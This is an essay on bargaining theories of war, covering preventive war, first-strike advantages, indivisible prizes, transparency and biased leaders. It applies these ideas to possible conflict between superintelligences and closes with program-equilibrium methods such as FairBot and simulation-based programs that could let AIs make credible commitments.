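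In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) thinks that private information is a strange explanation for some wars. If ignorance were the only obstacle to peace, a government that learned what its opponent really wanted would always rather concede it than fight, however much it was. But in 1939, the more British leaders learned about Hitler's aims, the less they believed they could satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he could see no way of accommodating him. Some uncertainty remained on both sides, but Powell doubts that it was the underlying cause of the war. To find other causes of war, he studies games in which nobody has private information.

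### Fighting before a rival grows stronger

A preventive war is one that a declining side starts while it is still strong. Suppose A and B have a prize worth 1 to divide today and another worth 1 to divide tomorrow. B would win a war today with probability 0.8, but A is getting stronger, so B's chance of winning a war tomorrow will be only 0.2. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and whoever wins a war today gets both prizes.

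War today is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to B and 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 to A.

If B waits, A can give it at most all of today's prize. Tomorrow A will expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from war, so it will not settle for less than 0.7 of tomorrow's prize, and B can get at most 0.3. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 to B, less than it expects from attacking now, so B attacks. If A can push B down to what war would be worth to B tomorrow, B gets only 0.1 of tomorrow's prize, and peace is worth at most 1.1.

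A binding promise would make both sides better off. Suppose that A gives B all of today's prize and promises it 0.6 of tomorrow's.

| Outcome | B's total | A's total |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Best peace for B without a binding promise | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Peace with a binding promise of 0.6 tomorrow | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Each side gets 0.1 more from the binding promise than from war. But if the promise isn't binding, A can get 0.7 of tomorrow's prize by fighting and only 0.4 by keeping the promise. B can see today that A would break it, so the promise is worthless to B.

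Fearon, who worked out the original version of this model, stresses that the declining side attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, not because it expects to be attacked later. The war can happen even if the two sides agree about their relative strength and neither suspects the other's motives. A may be entirely open about what it wants and may dislike war as much as B does, but B still has a reason to attack if A will take a better bargain when it can get one.

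Fearon's example is German policy in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans, and Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, might not survive the unrest that followed. Russia could in principle have gained by promising restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. In his account, this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war. He doesn't argue that it produced the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

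### How large the shift has to be

Powell gives a general condition for this kind of war. No promise is credible if it would leave A with less than A could get by fighting tomorrow. The most B can hope for from peace is therefore everything there is to divide, minus what A could get by fighting tomorrow. If B can get more than that from war today, it attacks. Rearranging this gives

A's war value tomorrow − A's war value today > total to be divided − both sides' war values today

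The left side measures the power shift by how much more A can secure for itself. The right side is the bargaining surplus, what A and B save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the surplus is 2 − (0.3 + 1.5) = 0.2, so there is war. Powell also discounts tomorrow's payoffs, which the example leaves out. If B's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, peace could be worth up to 1.6 to B and a deal would be possible. B is certain to attack only if its chance will fall below 0.4.

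The shift in power needed to cause war depends on how the losses from war grow with the stakes. Powell considers a dispute that continues indefinitely between patient states, in which war destroys a fixed fraction of everything they could ever divide. If the fraction is 20%, war follows when a side's probability of winning changes by more than 0.25 from one round of bargaining to the next. In Fearon's version, each side loses a fixed amount once. If the states care enough about the distant future, that loss is tiny compared with an endless series of prizes, and even a small permanent shift can lead to war.

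Some solutions don't require A to keep a promise to B. In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell notes that loans or foreign aid can help, because they increase what the rising side can hand over immediately. If A borrowed 0.3 from an outsider, it could give B 1.3 today, and B could still get up to 0.3 tomorrow, for a total of 1.6, which is more than the 1.5 it expects from war. A would repay the loan out of its 0.7 and keep 0.4, more than it expects from war. But the lender would need some way to collect from A once A was strong. If two superintelligences controlled nearly everything between them, no outsider could make or enforce such a loan.

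A could also limit its own rise. If it gave up enough of its new strength to keep B's chance at 0.45 tomorrow, peace could be worth up to 1.55 to B. Fearon sees this logic in the old European practice of compensation, in which states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. An AI could likewise hand over data centers, but it could not easily give up a discovery.

Powell is cautious about how often shifts in power are large enough to meet his condition. A declining state can offset part of the change by spending more on its army. The strongest statistical support he cites comes from American state politics rather than war. Political parties there that expect to lose power are more likely to pass rules that make their policies hard to reverse, even if those rules reduce efficiency.

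Superintelligence might itself cause a very large shift in power. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney considers governments racing to build one and puts the chance above 50% that a country would gain a decisive advantage over all others if it alone developed superintelligence. Nobody could then hold that country to its earlier treaties, so its rivals might have a reason to attack before it developed one. If B's chance of winning tomorrow fell to zero in the example above, peace would be worth at most 1.1 to B. The same reasoning would apply between two AIs if one were about to become much more powerful than the other.

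### When striking first pays

Fearon illustrates another commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. An agreement to leave each other alone would suit both, but without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep it. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been shot in the back can't retaliate.

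States face this problem when attacking first improves their odds. In the one-round example, A wins with probability 0.6, war costs A 0.1 and B 0.15, and the bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.75. If attacking first adds 0.1 to either side's chance of winning, then from striking first A can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and B can expect 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. Only divisions that give A between 0.6 and 0.65 keep both from attacking.

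If attacking first adds 0.2 instead, A wants at least 0.7 and B wants at least 0.45. No division can give them both that much. In general, no peaceful division is stable if

A's chance if it attacks first − A's chance if B attacks first > cA + cB

Both sides might still prefer a 60–40 split to war, since they can't both have the advantage of going first. But whichever split they agree on, at least one of them will do better by launching a surprise attack.

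Powell shows that this is also a problem of shifting power. When A keeps talking instead of attacking, it gives B the chance to strike first, which moves the odds in B's favor even though neither side has gained any soldiers.

Fearon limits the argument to cases where attacking first improves the chance of winning. If attacking first only reduces the attacker's losses, the range of stable deals narrows, but he finds that this commitment problem doesn't arise. If offensive weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, war may become less attractive to states that care mainly about survival. He also doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war by themselves. European leaders in 1914 thought these advantages were very large, yet they had stayed at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks first-strike advantages are more dangerous when combined with private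 information, because states can more easily miss a narrow range of stable deals.

### Concessions that make the other side stronger

Sometimes the thing in dispute is a source of military power. The Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967, are high ground, so whoever holds them has an advantage in any future war. A state might give up such a place to avoid fighting, but only if the other side could credibly promise not to use its new advantage to demand more.

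Fearon suggests that this may have contributed to the Winter War of 1939 between Finland and the Soviet Union. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad in a European war. The Finnish government refused, partly because it did not trust him to stop there.

Fearon found that concessions of this kind don't always lead to war. In a 1996 model that Powell discusses, A repeatedly demands territory, and each gain makes A a little stronger. If small pieces of territory always produce small changes in the odds of winning a war, the two sides never fight. A takes one slice at a time, each just small enough that B would rather give it up than go to war. B steadily loses territory, and A has no reason to fight either because it collects everything saved by avoiding war.

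War becomes possible when a small concession sharply raises the other side's chance of winning. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win and war would destroy 20% of everything. Over a long future, war is worth an average share of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each. A holds only 0.3 of the territory, so it will fight unless it gets more. But the next piece of land contains a ridge that would raise A's chance of winning to 0.8. Once A held the ridge, it could get 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 by fighting, which would leave at most 0.36 for B. Since B expects 0.4 from fighting now, it refuses to give up the ridge, and A attacks. If A could commit to stopping at half of the territory after taking the ridge, each side would get 0.5.

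How large a jump it takes to cause war depends on who has the upper hand in bargaining. If B does, B keeps the savings from peace, which can make up for some loss of power. Powell calculates that if war destroys 20%, the odds must then jump by at least 0.25 for B to fight. If A has the upper hand, B already gets no more than war would give it, so a jump of any size can make B fight if the states are patient enough.

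This applies to AIs because they would have reason to fight over computing hardware and energy, which they could also use to fight. Fearon's result is mildly encouraging here, since two AIs could transfer hardware a few machines at a time, so that no single transfer changed either side's odds of winning by much. But they could not do this with a single invention that gave its owner a large military advantage.

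### Prizes that cannot be divided

Indivisibility seems to be a separate cause of war. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 began with a dispute over who would take the Spanish throne, which could not be divided between two princes. In principle they could have taken turns, but Fearon remarks that alternating kings would have violated too many conventions to be workable.

A lottery is another way to share something that can't be divided. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families and so avoided expensive wars. Powell argues more generally that war already works like a lottery for the prize, except that it also destroys things, so both sides would prefer a peaceful lottery with the same odds. In the one-round example, A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.25. A lottery with a 60% chance for A would raise these to 0.6 and 0.4.

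Whichever side loses the lottery would still fight. The loser is left with nothing, but A could still get 0.5 by going to war, and B could get 0.25. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway. He concludes that indivisibility is a commitment problem.

He extends this argument to risk-acceptant parties, who may prefer war to every fixed division of the prize. They too would do better with a peaceful lottery with the same odds as war, if they could trust each other to accept the result. This leaves private information and commitment problems as the two explanations for war between rational parties, which supports the first premise of the argument for peace among superintelligences. It also makes the second premise more demanding, since the AIs would have to solve all of these problems through commitment.

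Wei Dai gave a simple example in reply to a reader who thought that wars happen only when the two sides don't both know who would win. Suppose that countries A and B both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if A lost the roll, it could go to war anyway. B's chance of being conquered would then be

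0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

B's chance of staying independent would fall from 10% to 1%, but B would avoid the cost of war nine times out of ten, saving $0.9 trillion on average. If B values its independence at more than $10 trillion, it does better by fighting than by accepting the die roll.

Dai also considered a deal in which B would submit and A would pay it for giving up its 10% chance. But once A had taken over, it could seize everything B owned, including the payment, and B would be too weak to stop it. This makes the deal worthless, even though the two countries agreed about the odds from the start.

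### The cost of staying armed

All these examples include the cost of fighting but leave out the cost of staying armed in peacetime. Powell shows that adding the cost of armies creates another reason to fight, even if the balance of power never changes. Suppose the world's resources yield 1 a year, A and B each control half, and each must spend 0.15 a year on defense to deter the other. That leaves each with 0.35 a year. Suppose also that each would have an even chance of winning a war that destroyed 20% of the resources. The winner would have 0.8 a year and would no longer need an army. Over a long future, each side therefore expects about 0.4 a year from fighting, so both prefer war to the 0.35 a year they get from an armed peace.

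President Dwight Eisenhower had a similar worry in 1953. He wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the country would have to consider whether to start a war at the best moment it could find.

A binding agreement to disarm would give A and B 0.5 each. They can't reach one if either could secretly or suddenly rearm, because neither can rely on the other's promise not to, just as the declining side in a preventive war can't rely on the rising side's promise.

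### Which kinds of transparency would help

Transparency about present strength doesn't help B in the preventive war example, since B already knows all the odds. It could even make a first strike more tempting by showing an attacker where to aim. Transparency about what each side is building is more useful. Debs and Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid power shifts result from decisions to invest in military strength rather than from economic growth not aimed at a rival. If others can see such an investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it, and there is peace.

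Suppose that, in the two-period example, A will rise only if it starts building a new weapon today, which will be ready tomorrow. If A doesn't build it, B's chance of winning stays at 0.8, and the two sides might agree to give A 0.2 of each prize, or 0.4 in total. If A builds the weapon openly, B attacks today and A gets only 0.3, so A has no reason to build it.

If A can build the weapon in secret, it gets 0.2 today and at least 0.7 tomorrow. B knows that A is tempted to do this and may attack on suspicion, even if A has built nothing. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, gives the example of Iran, which says that its nuclear program is peaceful but would say the same if the program were meant to shift the balance of power with the United States.

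This is a reason to expect peace among transparent AIs even if they do not trust one another's promises. But it works only if the others can see the project early enough to attack before it succeeds. An AI growing stronger through better software would have to open its research to inspection as well as its data centers. Transparency also does not deter growth that nobody chose, such as when an AI gains resources because its region's economy is doing well.

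Transparency about preferences could prevent a preventive war or help cause one. *Hedging for Better Bets*, a 2019 article, models a declining state that does not know whether a rising state's goals conflict with its own. The declining state can contain its rival in limited ways without going to war. This gives a hostile rival less reason to feign cooperation, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions, good enough to prevent war even when the power shift is large. In this model, a preventive war is rational only if the declining state knows that their goals are incompatible. Two AIs with compatible goals would therefore gain by proving it. But if one wanted a universe of staples and the other a universe of paperclips, proof of their goals would remove the doubt that might have kept the declining one from attacking.

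Transparency about decision procedures addresses the problem most directly, but it is not enough by itself. Suppose A lets B inspect exactly how it will choose tomorrow, and B finds that A will take the best bargain available then. B has now confirmed that A will demand at least 0.7, so B attacks today. Inspection helps only if A first changes its decision procedure so that it will hand over 0.6 tomorrow. A has good reason to do this, since it gets 0.4 under the binding promise and only 0.3 from war.

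The same kind of change would make the other bargains possible. The loser of a lottery would have to be unable to fight over the result, and the new owner of the ridge unable to use it to demand more. To prevent surprise attacks, both sides would have to bind themselves at the same time, because the first to do so would be exposed to the other.

Such commitments would also have to survive the growth in power that made them necessary. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers deals in which major powers agree to share resources after AGI arrives, and warns that these would need much stronger enforcement than international agreements have now. In the two-period example, A has to keep its promise when A is at its strongest. B would have to verify today that the promise will bind both A as it is now and any more capable version of itself that A builds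 before tomorrow.

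## How much of human war does the theory explain?

International relations scholars now widely accept the bargaining theory. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) compares its rise, with some modesty, to the Copernican revolution. Popular textbooks teach it in place of the older view that states fight for gain.

It is harder to show that private information and commitment problems cause real wars. A government that hides its strength from a rival usually hides it from historians too, and nobody can rerun a crisis to see whether a binding promise would have prevented war.

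### A laboratory test

Experimenters can get around this difficulty by inventing a dispute and controlling what the players know and can promise. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) used laboratory experiments to separate the effects of private information from those of the commitment problem. The commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict. When power was going to shift, conflict was about as common with private information as without it, with no statistically significant difference.

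This second result concerns players who faced a coming shift in power, so it doesn't show that private information is harmless when power is stable. The experiment may also have missed a small effect. But the results suggest that when one side is about to grow stronger, revealing private information may do little for peace unless that side can also make a binding commitment.

Because a laboratory game is very different from a war, Quek also studied how Japan's leaders made decisions on the eve of the Pacific War, and found the history consistent with the experiments.

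### The invasion of Iraq

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, saying that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion, it found that Iraq had none. Lake (2010) used this war to test the theory in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*. He credits the theory with identifying a real commitment problem, since Iraq could not credibly promise to stay disarmed.

But Lake thinks the theory leaves out much of what turned this problem into a war. The Bush administration already believed that Saddam was uniquely evil. Saddam was addressing several audiences and could not signal accurately to all of them. Both governments misjudged the situation, mostly through self-deception rather than because the other side kept secrets. The theory also omits the cost of governing a defeated country and the domestic groups with an interest in war. Lake concludes that scholars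 need a new theory based on how decision-makers actually behave.

Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue in *What Caused the Iraq War?* that rational governments could have fought this war. They apply their model of secret weapons programs, in which a state attacks because it may not detect a rival's program in time. A nuclear-armed Iraq would have been safe from any foreign attempt to overthrow its government, while the Gulf War of 1991 suggested that the United States could defeat a non-nuclear Iraq with fairly small losses. The attacks of September 11, 2001 made American leaders less confident that their intelligence agencies would notice a threat in time. Saddam agreed in September 2002 to readmit United Nations inspectors after almost four years, but their findings were ambiguous.

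This could lead to war, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that an Iraqi nuclear weapon would do the United States 100 units of harm and a preventive war would do it 5. If there is a 10% chance that Iraq will secretly build the weapon, the expected harm from waiting is 10 units, so the United States does better by attacking. Yet nine out of ten such wars would be mistakes, because Iraq would not have built the weapon. Debs and Monteiro point out that the conditions that made the war attractive also made it more likely to be mistaken.

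The model can also explain why the United States did not attack North Korea, which really had a nuclear weapons program. North Korea could have done heavy damage with conventional weapons, and the United States had few military options against it even before it built a bomb. If war would do the United States 50 units of harm and a North Korean bomb would do only 30, war is not worthwhile even if the United States is certain that the program exists.

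Lake objects that everyone in the administration, and nearly everyone outside it, was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing these weapons, so uncertainty could not have been the problem. Debs and Monteiro answer that officials were not certain either way, and could not rule out a program or be sure of catching a future one before it succeeded. They agree that misperceptions and multiple audiences belong in a full history of the war, but deny that the war required either. They also worry that a theory allowing governments to make any kind of mistake could explain anything.

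Their reply shows that the war could have resulted from rational choices, given American leaders' estimates of the danger and the cost. It explains less about where those estimates came from. Debs and Monteiro concede that their framework can't explain why the administration thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much. Their explanation also depends on American leaders expecting a low cost of war, and Lake's point about governing Iraq afterward suggests that they underestimated it. In the example, the United States would do better to wait if it expected war to cost 15 instead of 5.

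Iraq also illustrates a problem with transparency about strength. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons programs after the invasion, concluded that Saddam had wanted to benefit from ambiguity in dealing with Iran, Israel and audiences at home. Evidence that reassured Washington could have made Iraq look weak to the others. A party with several rivals may therefore need a way to show evidence to one without revealing it to the rest.

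### Why individual wars are hard to predict

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, accepts most of Fearon's reasoning but argues that it makes individual wars unpredictable. When governments bargain, they account for everything they know about each other, so this knowledge affects the terms of a deal and gives them no reason to fight. A crisis turns into war when one side happens to underestimate how much the other will insist on. If some visible sign distinguished these crises, rational governments would notice it and adjust their demands. Gartzke concludes that only chance explains why a particular crisis became a war.

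The original article supported this with a version of Fearon's $100 example in which the chance of war seemed to be 50%. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, found a mistake in the calculation. The odds are still even and fighting still costs A $20, but A doesn't know B's cost, which is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum C. Gartzke had assumed that A would demand whatever an average B would just accept. But A also has to consider its own loss if B refuses, so it demands $10 less than that. The chance of war is then

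1/2 − 10/C

If B's cost could be as high as $50, A demands $65 and the chance of war is 30%. If B's cost could be at most $20, A demands only $50 and there is no war.

Coletta and Gartzke conclude that the theory is harder to test than Gartzke had thought. Researchers can't measure these costs well in real crises, so they don't know what rate of war would confirm the model. The correction also weakens the comparison with a coin toss, because in the corrected model the chance of war depends partly on things A knows, such as its own cost of fighting.

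Defenders of the theory can accept that individual wars are unpredictable. Lake and Wan describe this unpredictability as an important corollary of private information. Debs and Monteiro add that information and commitment problems are always present but vary in severity, so the theory can still help predict when war is more likely. Their model implies that the risk rises when weapons programs are harder to detect, or when the losses from a preventive war would be small compared with the power shift it would prevent.

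Gartzke also doubts that commitment problems cause many wars. If a rival's future growth is a reason to start fighting, it is also a reason to keep fighting until one side is unable to continue. Preventive wars should therefore be long and very destructive, which should deter governments from starting them. In the earlier two-period example, the declining side attacked when war cost each side 0.1. If a war in either period cost each side more than 0.2, a peaceful deal could give the declining side more than an attack would.

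In Quek's experiments, however, the commitment problem greatly increased conflict. But players in a laboratory do not face ruin, so the experiments can't show how often governments would risk it. Gartzke's argument would also be weaker if one side could quickly destroy the other's ability to grow, with little loss to itself.

### Disagreement and overconfidence

Fearon assumes that rational parties with the same information would agree about who is likely to win. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner questioned this in *Rationalist Explanations for War?* (2000), which Coletta and Gartzke call an informal critique of Fearon's private-information explanation. Wars are rare and differ greatly from one another, so two careful analysts might study the same armies and reach different conclusions, even if neither has private information.

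If they can, war needs neither secrets nor broken promises. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is pA and B thinks A's chance is pB. No deal looks acceptable to both if

pA − pB > cA + cB

With the costs of 0.1 and 0.15 used earlier, a disagreement of more than 25 percentage points would be enough.

Fey and Ramsay's proof that mutual optimism can't cause war does not settle this, because it assumes that both sides started with the same beliefs. Gartzke argues instead that the beliefs of rational governments must be right on average, since a government whose beliefs were systematically wrong would do better to change them. His argument is more convincing for poker players, who play many hands, than for governments that may fight one major war in a generation.

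People can also be more certain than their evidence justifies, which psychologists call overprecision. In *Are You Certain?*, Schub used declassified documents from Cold War crises to measure how certain American leaders were about their opponents' military characteristics. Certainty favored peace when the evidence justified it, as the bargaining theory implies, but not when it came from overprecision. Schub finds that overprecision is most likely when the people who oversee diplomacy don't help make the estimates, or when leaders have no combat experience.

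The earlier example of a resolute or reluctant opponent shows why false certainty is dangerous. If there is a 70% chance that B is resolute, A does best to make the safe demand of 0.65, which avoids war. But if A is sure that B is reluctant, it demands 0.9 and goes to war 70% of the time.

### Leaders who do not pay for war

A war that looks irrational for a country may be rational for its leader. Fearon's model leaves out leaders who escape the costs of war, though he acknowledges that they matter a great deal in practice. Jackson and Morelli put such leaders at the center of their model in *Political Bias and War*. They define a leader's political bias as the share of the gains from war that the leader would receive, divided by the share of the country's wealth that the leader has at risk. An unbiased leader has a ratio of 1. A leader who has 1% of the country's wealth at risk but would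 receive 3% of the gains has a ratio of 3. The gains can also include power or a better chance of reelection.

Suppose two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each country 10, and the winner takes 20 from the loser. Each country can expect to gain 0.5 × 20 = 10 in spoils and to lose 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so neither has a reason to fight. But suppose one country's leader receives 3% of its gains and bears 1% of its losses, which is a bias of 3. The leader can expect to gain 0.3 and lose 0.2, and so wants war even though the country would be worse off.

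If the other country has an unbiased leader, it can buy peace. War would cost it 10 on average, so it would pay up to 10 to avoid it. The biased leader receives 3% of any payment and will accept anything above about 3.3. But if both leaders have a bias of 3, both want war and no payment can prevent it, even with full information and perfectly enforceable treaties.

This is a serious gap in the theory, because neither private information nor a commitment problem between the countries is the cause. Defenders can reply that the theory still works if each leader, rather than each country, counts as a party. Lake and Wan describe much recent research of this kind, which explains apparently irrational wars by the incentives of leaders, advisers and voters. This change preserves the method, but the theory can then no longer guarantee that some peaceful deal always exists.

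Unbiased leaders may also fight if nobody can enforce treaties. A country that receives a payment might attack anyway. Jackson and Morelli find that a payment therefore keeps the peace only if it leaves the recipient with nothing to gain from war. Whether such a payment exists depends on how strongly wealth affects the chance of winning.

Democracies rarely fight one another. Jackson and Morelli suggest that leaders' incentives may be one reason, since democratic leaders are usually less biased and two of them can reach a deal more easily. Lake and Wan credit the theory with a different explanation, which is that democratic politics is open and so gives other governments more information. If openness explains the peace, then the peace is evidence that transparency prevents war, but if leaders' incentives explain it, it is evidence only that war is rarer when those who decide on it also bear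 its costs.

Countries may even benefit from choosing biased leaders. A leader who is willing to fight can extract payments that an unbiased one could not. Jackson and Morelli find that when payments are possible, at least one of the two countries will choose a biased leader. War can follow if the countries choose their leaders before they know how rich and powerful their opponent will be.

### Which causes superintelligence might remove

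Superintelligences might avoid many of the mistakes that Lake and Schub describe. They would presumably be better at estimating the cost of governing a conquered territory and at recognizing when they lacked the evidence to be certain. These advantages would be smaller if their rivals were also superintelligences, and so much harder to predict than any human government. Kirshner's problem might remain if AIs with different training could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

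Biased leadership could disappear if each AI were a single agent that received all the gains and suffered all the losses from a war. This might not be true of an AI that ran a company or a country for someone else, or of a group of AIs with separate interests.

Better reasoning alone would not remove the causes of war that Fearon identified. A perfectly rational party can still gain by hiding its weakness or refuse to trust a rival that will soon be stronger. It may also have a reason to appoint or build a biased negotiator that is more willing to fight than it is. The human evidence against the theory comes largely from errors and divided interests that superintelligences might not have, so the theory could describe superintelligences better than it describes people.

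## Could superintelligences bind themselves to peaceful bargains?

Even if each AI could read the other's decision procedure correctly, they might still go to war, as the preventive war example showed. To avoid this, each AI also needs a decision procedure that keeps the peace provided that the other's does too. Game theorists have studied such procedures through program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting.

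### Programs that cooperate with copies of themselves

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5. In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and otherwise defects.

Two copies cooperate, so each player gets 3. If A switched to any other program, B's program would detect the difference and defect, and A would get at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation is a Nash equilibrium even though they play only once.

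The program avoids circular reasoning because it responds to the other program's text, not to its action. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows how responding to actions can fail. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements.

But this kind of cooperation is fragile. The AI researcher Andrew Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one program's code would make the other program defect, even though the comment has no effect on what the first program does.

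### Programs that look for a proof

A more flexible program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how the other program's code is written. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study one called FairBot, which cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

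When two FairBots meet, each looks for a proof about a program that is looking for a proof about it, so it may seem that neither could ever succeed. In fact they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a proof system can prove that a statement S would be true if S had a proof, then the system can prove S itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
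2. If S had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so S would be true.
3. The proof system can establish step 2 from the code of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, but the outcome depends on what they try to prove. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, points out that the logic does not depend on which action is called cooperation. If each program looked for a proof that the other would defect, and defected when it found one, both would defect, so perfect transparency would lead to the worse outcome.

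FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but exploits unconditional cooperators. An AI that promised peace unconditionally would have no protection against a rival like PrudentBot.

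The original FairBot has no limit on how long it can search for a proof. Critch showed that two FairBots that consider only proofs up to a certain length will still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since used a computer to check proofs of this kind of cooperation. Levine lists the required proof length as an open problem.

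### Programs that simulate each other

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove much about a program as hard to interpret as a large neural network. A program could instead simulate the other program and copy what it does, but if both programs did this, they would simulate each other forever.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) prevents this with the method mentioned earlier, a small chance of cooperating without running the simulation. Suppose the chance is 1%. A's program will probably run B's, which will probably run A's again, and so on until, after about 100 steps on average, one of them cooperates without running a simulation. The program simulating it then cooperates too, as does every program before that, so both players cooperate.

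If A submitted a program that always defects, B would cooperate 1% of the time and defect 99% of the time. A would get 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 on average, much less than the 3 it gets by cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

Programs that simulate and programs that look for proofs can also cooperate with each other, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Suppose A's program cooperates if it can prove that B's will cooperate whenever A's does. B's program either cooperates unconditionally or simulates A's and copies its choice, so the proof is easy. Two AIs might therefore cooperate even if their developers chose different methods.

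Simulation is harder with more than two players. In Yudkowsky's world of 20 superintelligences, a program that simulated the other 19 would start 19 more programs that might each simulate 19 others, and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines the number of layers of simulation. The programs can also check the simulated rounds to find who defected first and punish that player. Without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot achieve every outcome that exact-copy programs can.

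### What conditional commitments can achieve

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one example of a much more general result. Kalai and colleagues consider players who can make conditional commitments. They prove that in any two-player game with finitely many actions, an outcome can be an equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

- The players could produce it by acting together, including by holding a lottery.
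- It gives each player, on average, at least as much as that player could get if the other did everything possible to hold its payoff down.

Economists call results of this kind folk theorems. This one covers every efficient outcome that meets the second condition, and the players can choose not to commit. It also extends to more players if those who punish a defector can coordinate.

The lottery matters when the players cannot divide a prize. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, each player can fight or relinquish. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both relinquish, each gets 0. Without commitments both fight, because each does better by fighting whatever the other does. If they could commit to a coin toss to decide who relinquishes, each would get 5 on average.

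Tennenholtz's programs cannot do this, because each makes its random choices separately. If the players must be treated equally, the programs do best when each fights with probability 5/8. This gives each player only about 3.1, because sometimes both fight and sometimes neither does.

Kalai and colleagues let the players hold a lottery that neither can rig. Each player picks a random number between 0 and 1. Their commitment devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If A picks 0.7 and B picks 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3. As long as B picks at random, all results are equally likely whatever A picks, so A cannot improve its chances. To give A a 60% chance of the prize, the players can agree that A gets it if the result is below 0.6.

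Neither player may see the other's number before picking its own. For an even lottery, Kalai and colleagues suggest a way to ensure this without a referee. Each player publishes a very large number that is the product of two or three primes, and reveals the factors later. One player wins if both used the same number of primes, and the other wins otherwise. This works only if neither player can factor the other's number too early, which may not be a safe assumption about superintelligences.

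### Preventing a preventive war

In the earlier example of a preventive war, B attacks because A will be stronger tomorrow and cannot credibly promise to give up enough of tomorrow's prize. Each day's prize is worth 1, and war today is worth 1.5 to B and 0.3 to A.

Now suppose that, before anything else happens, each side submits a program that will control what it does on both days. They can both submit programs that follow this plan:

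1. Check whether the other program is bound to the plan.
2. If it is, let B have all of today's prize and 0.6 of tomorrow's, and do not fight on either day.
3. If it is not, fight today.

A gets 0.4 under this plan. If A submitted a program that would demand more tomorrow, B's program would detect this and attack today, leaving A with 0.3. B gets 1.6 under the plan and only 1.5 by attacking, so it has no reason to switch either. The promise is now credible because B can see that A's program will keep it after A has become stronger.

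The same method works for other promises:

| B's share of tomorrow's prize | B's total | A's total | Who prefers war today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.45 | 0.55 | B |
| 0.55 | 1.55 | 0.45 | Neither |
| 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.40 | Neither |
| 0.65 | 1.65 | 0.35 | Neither |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.25 | A |

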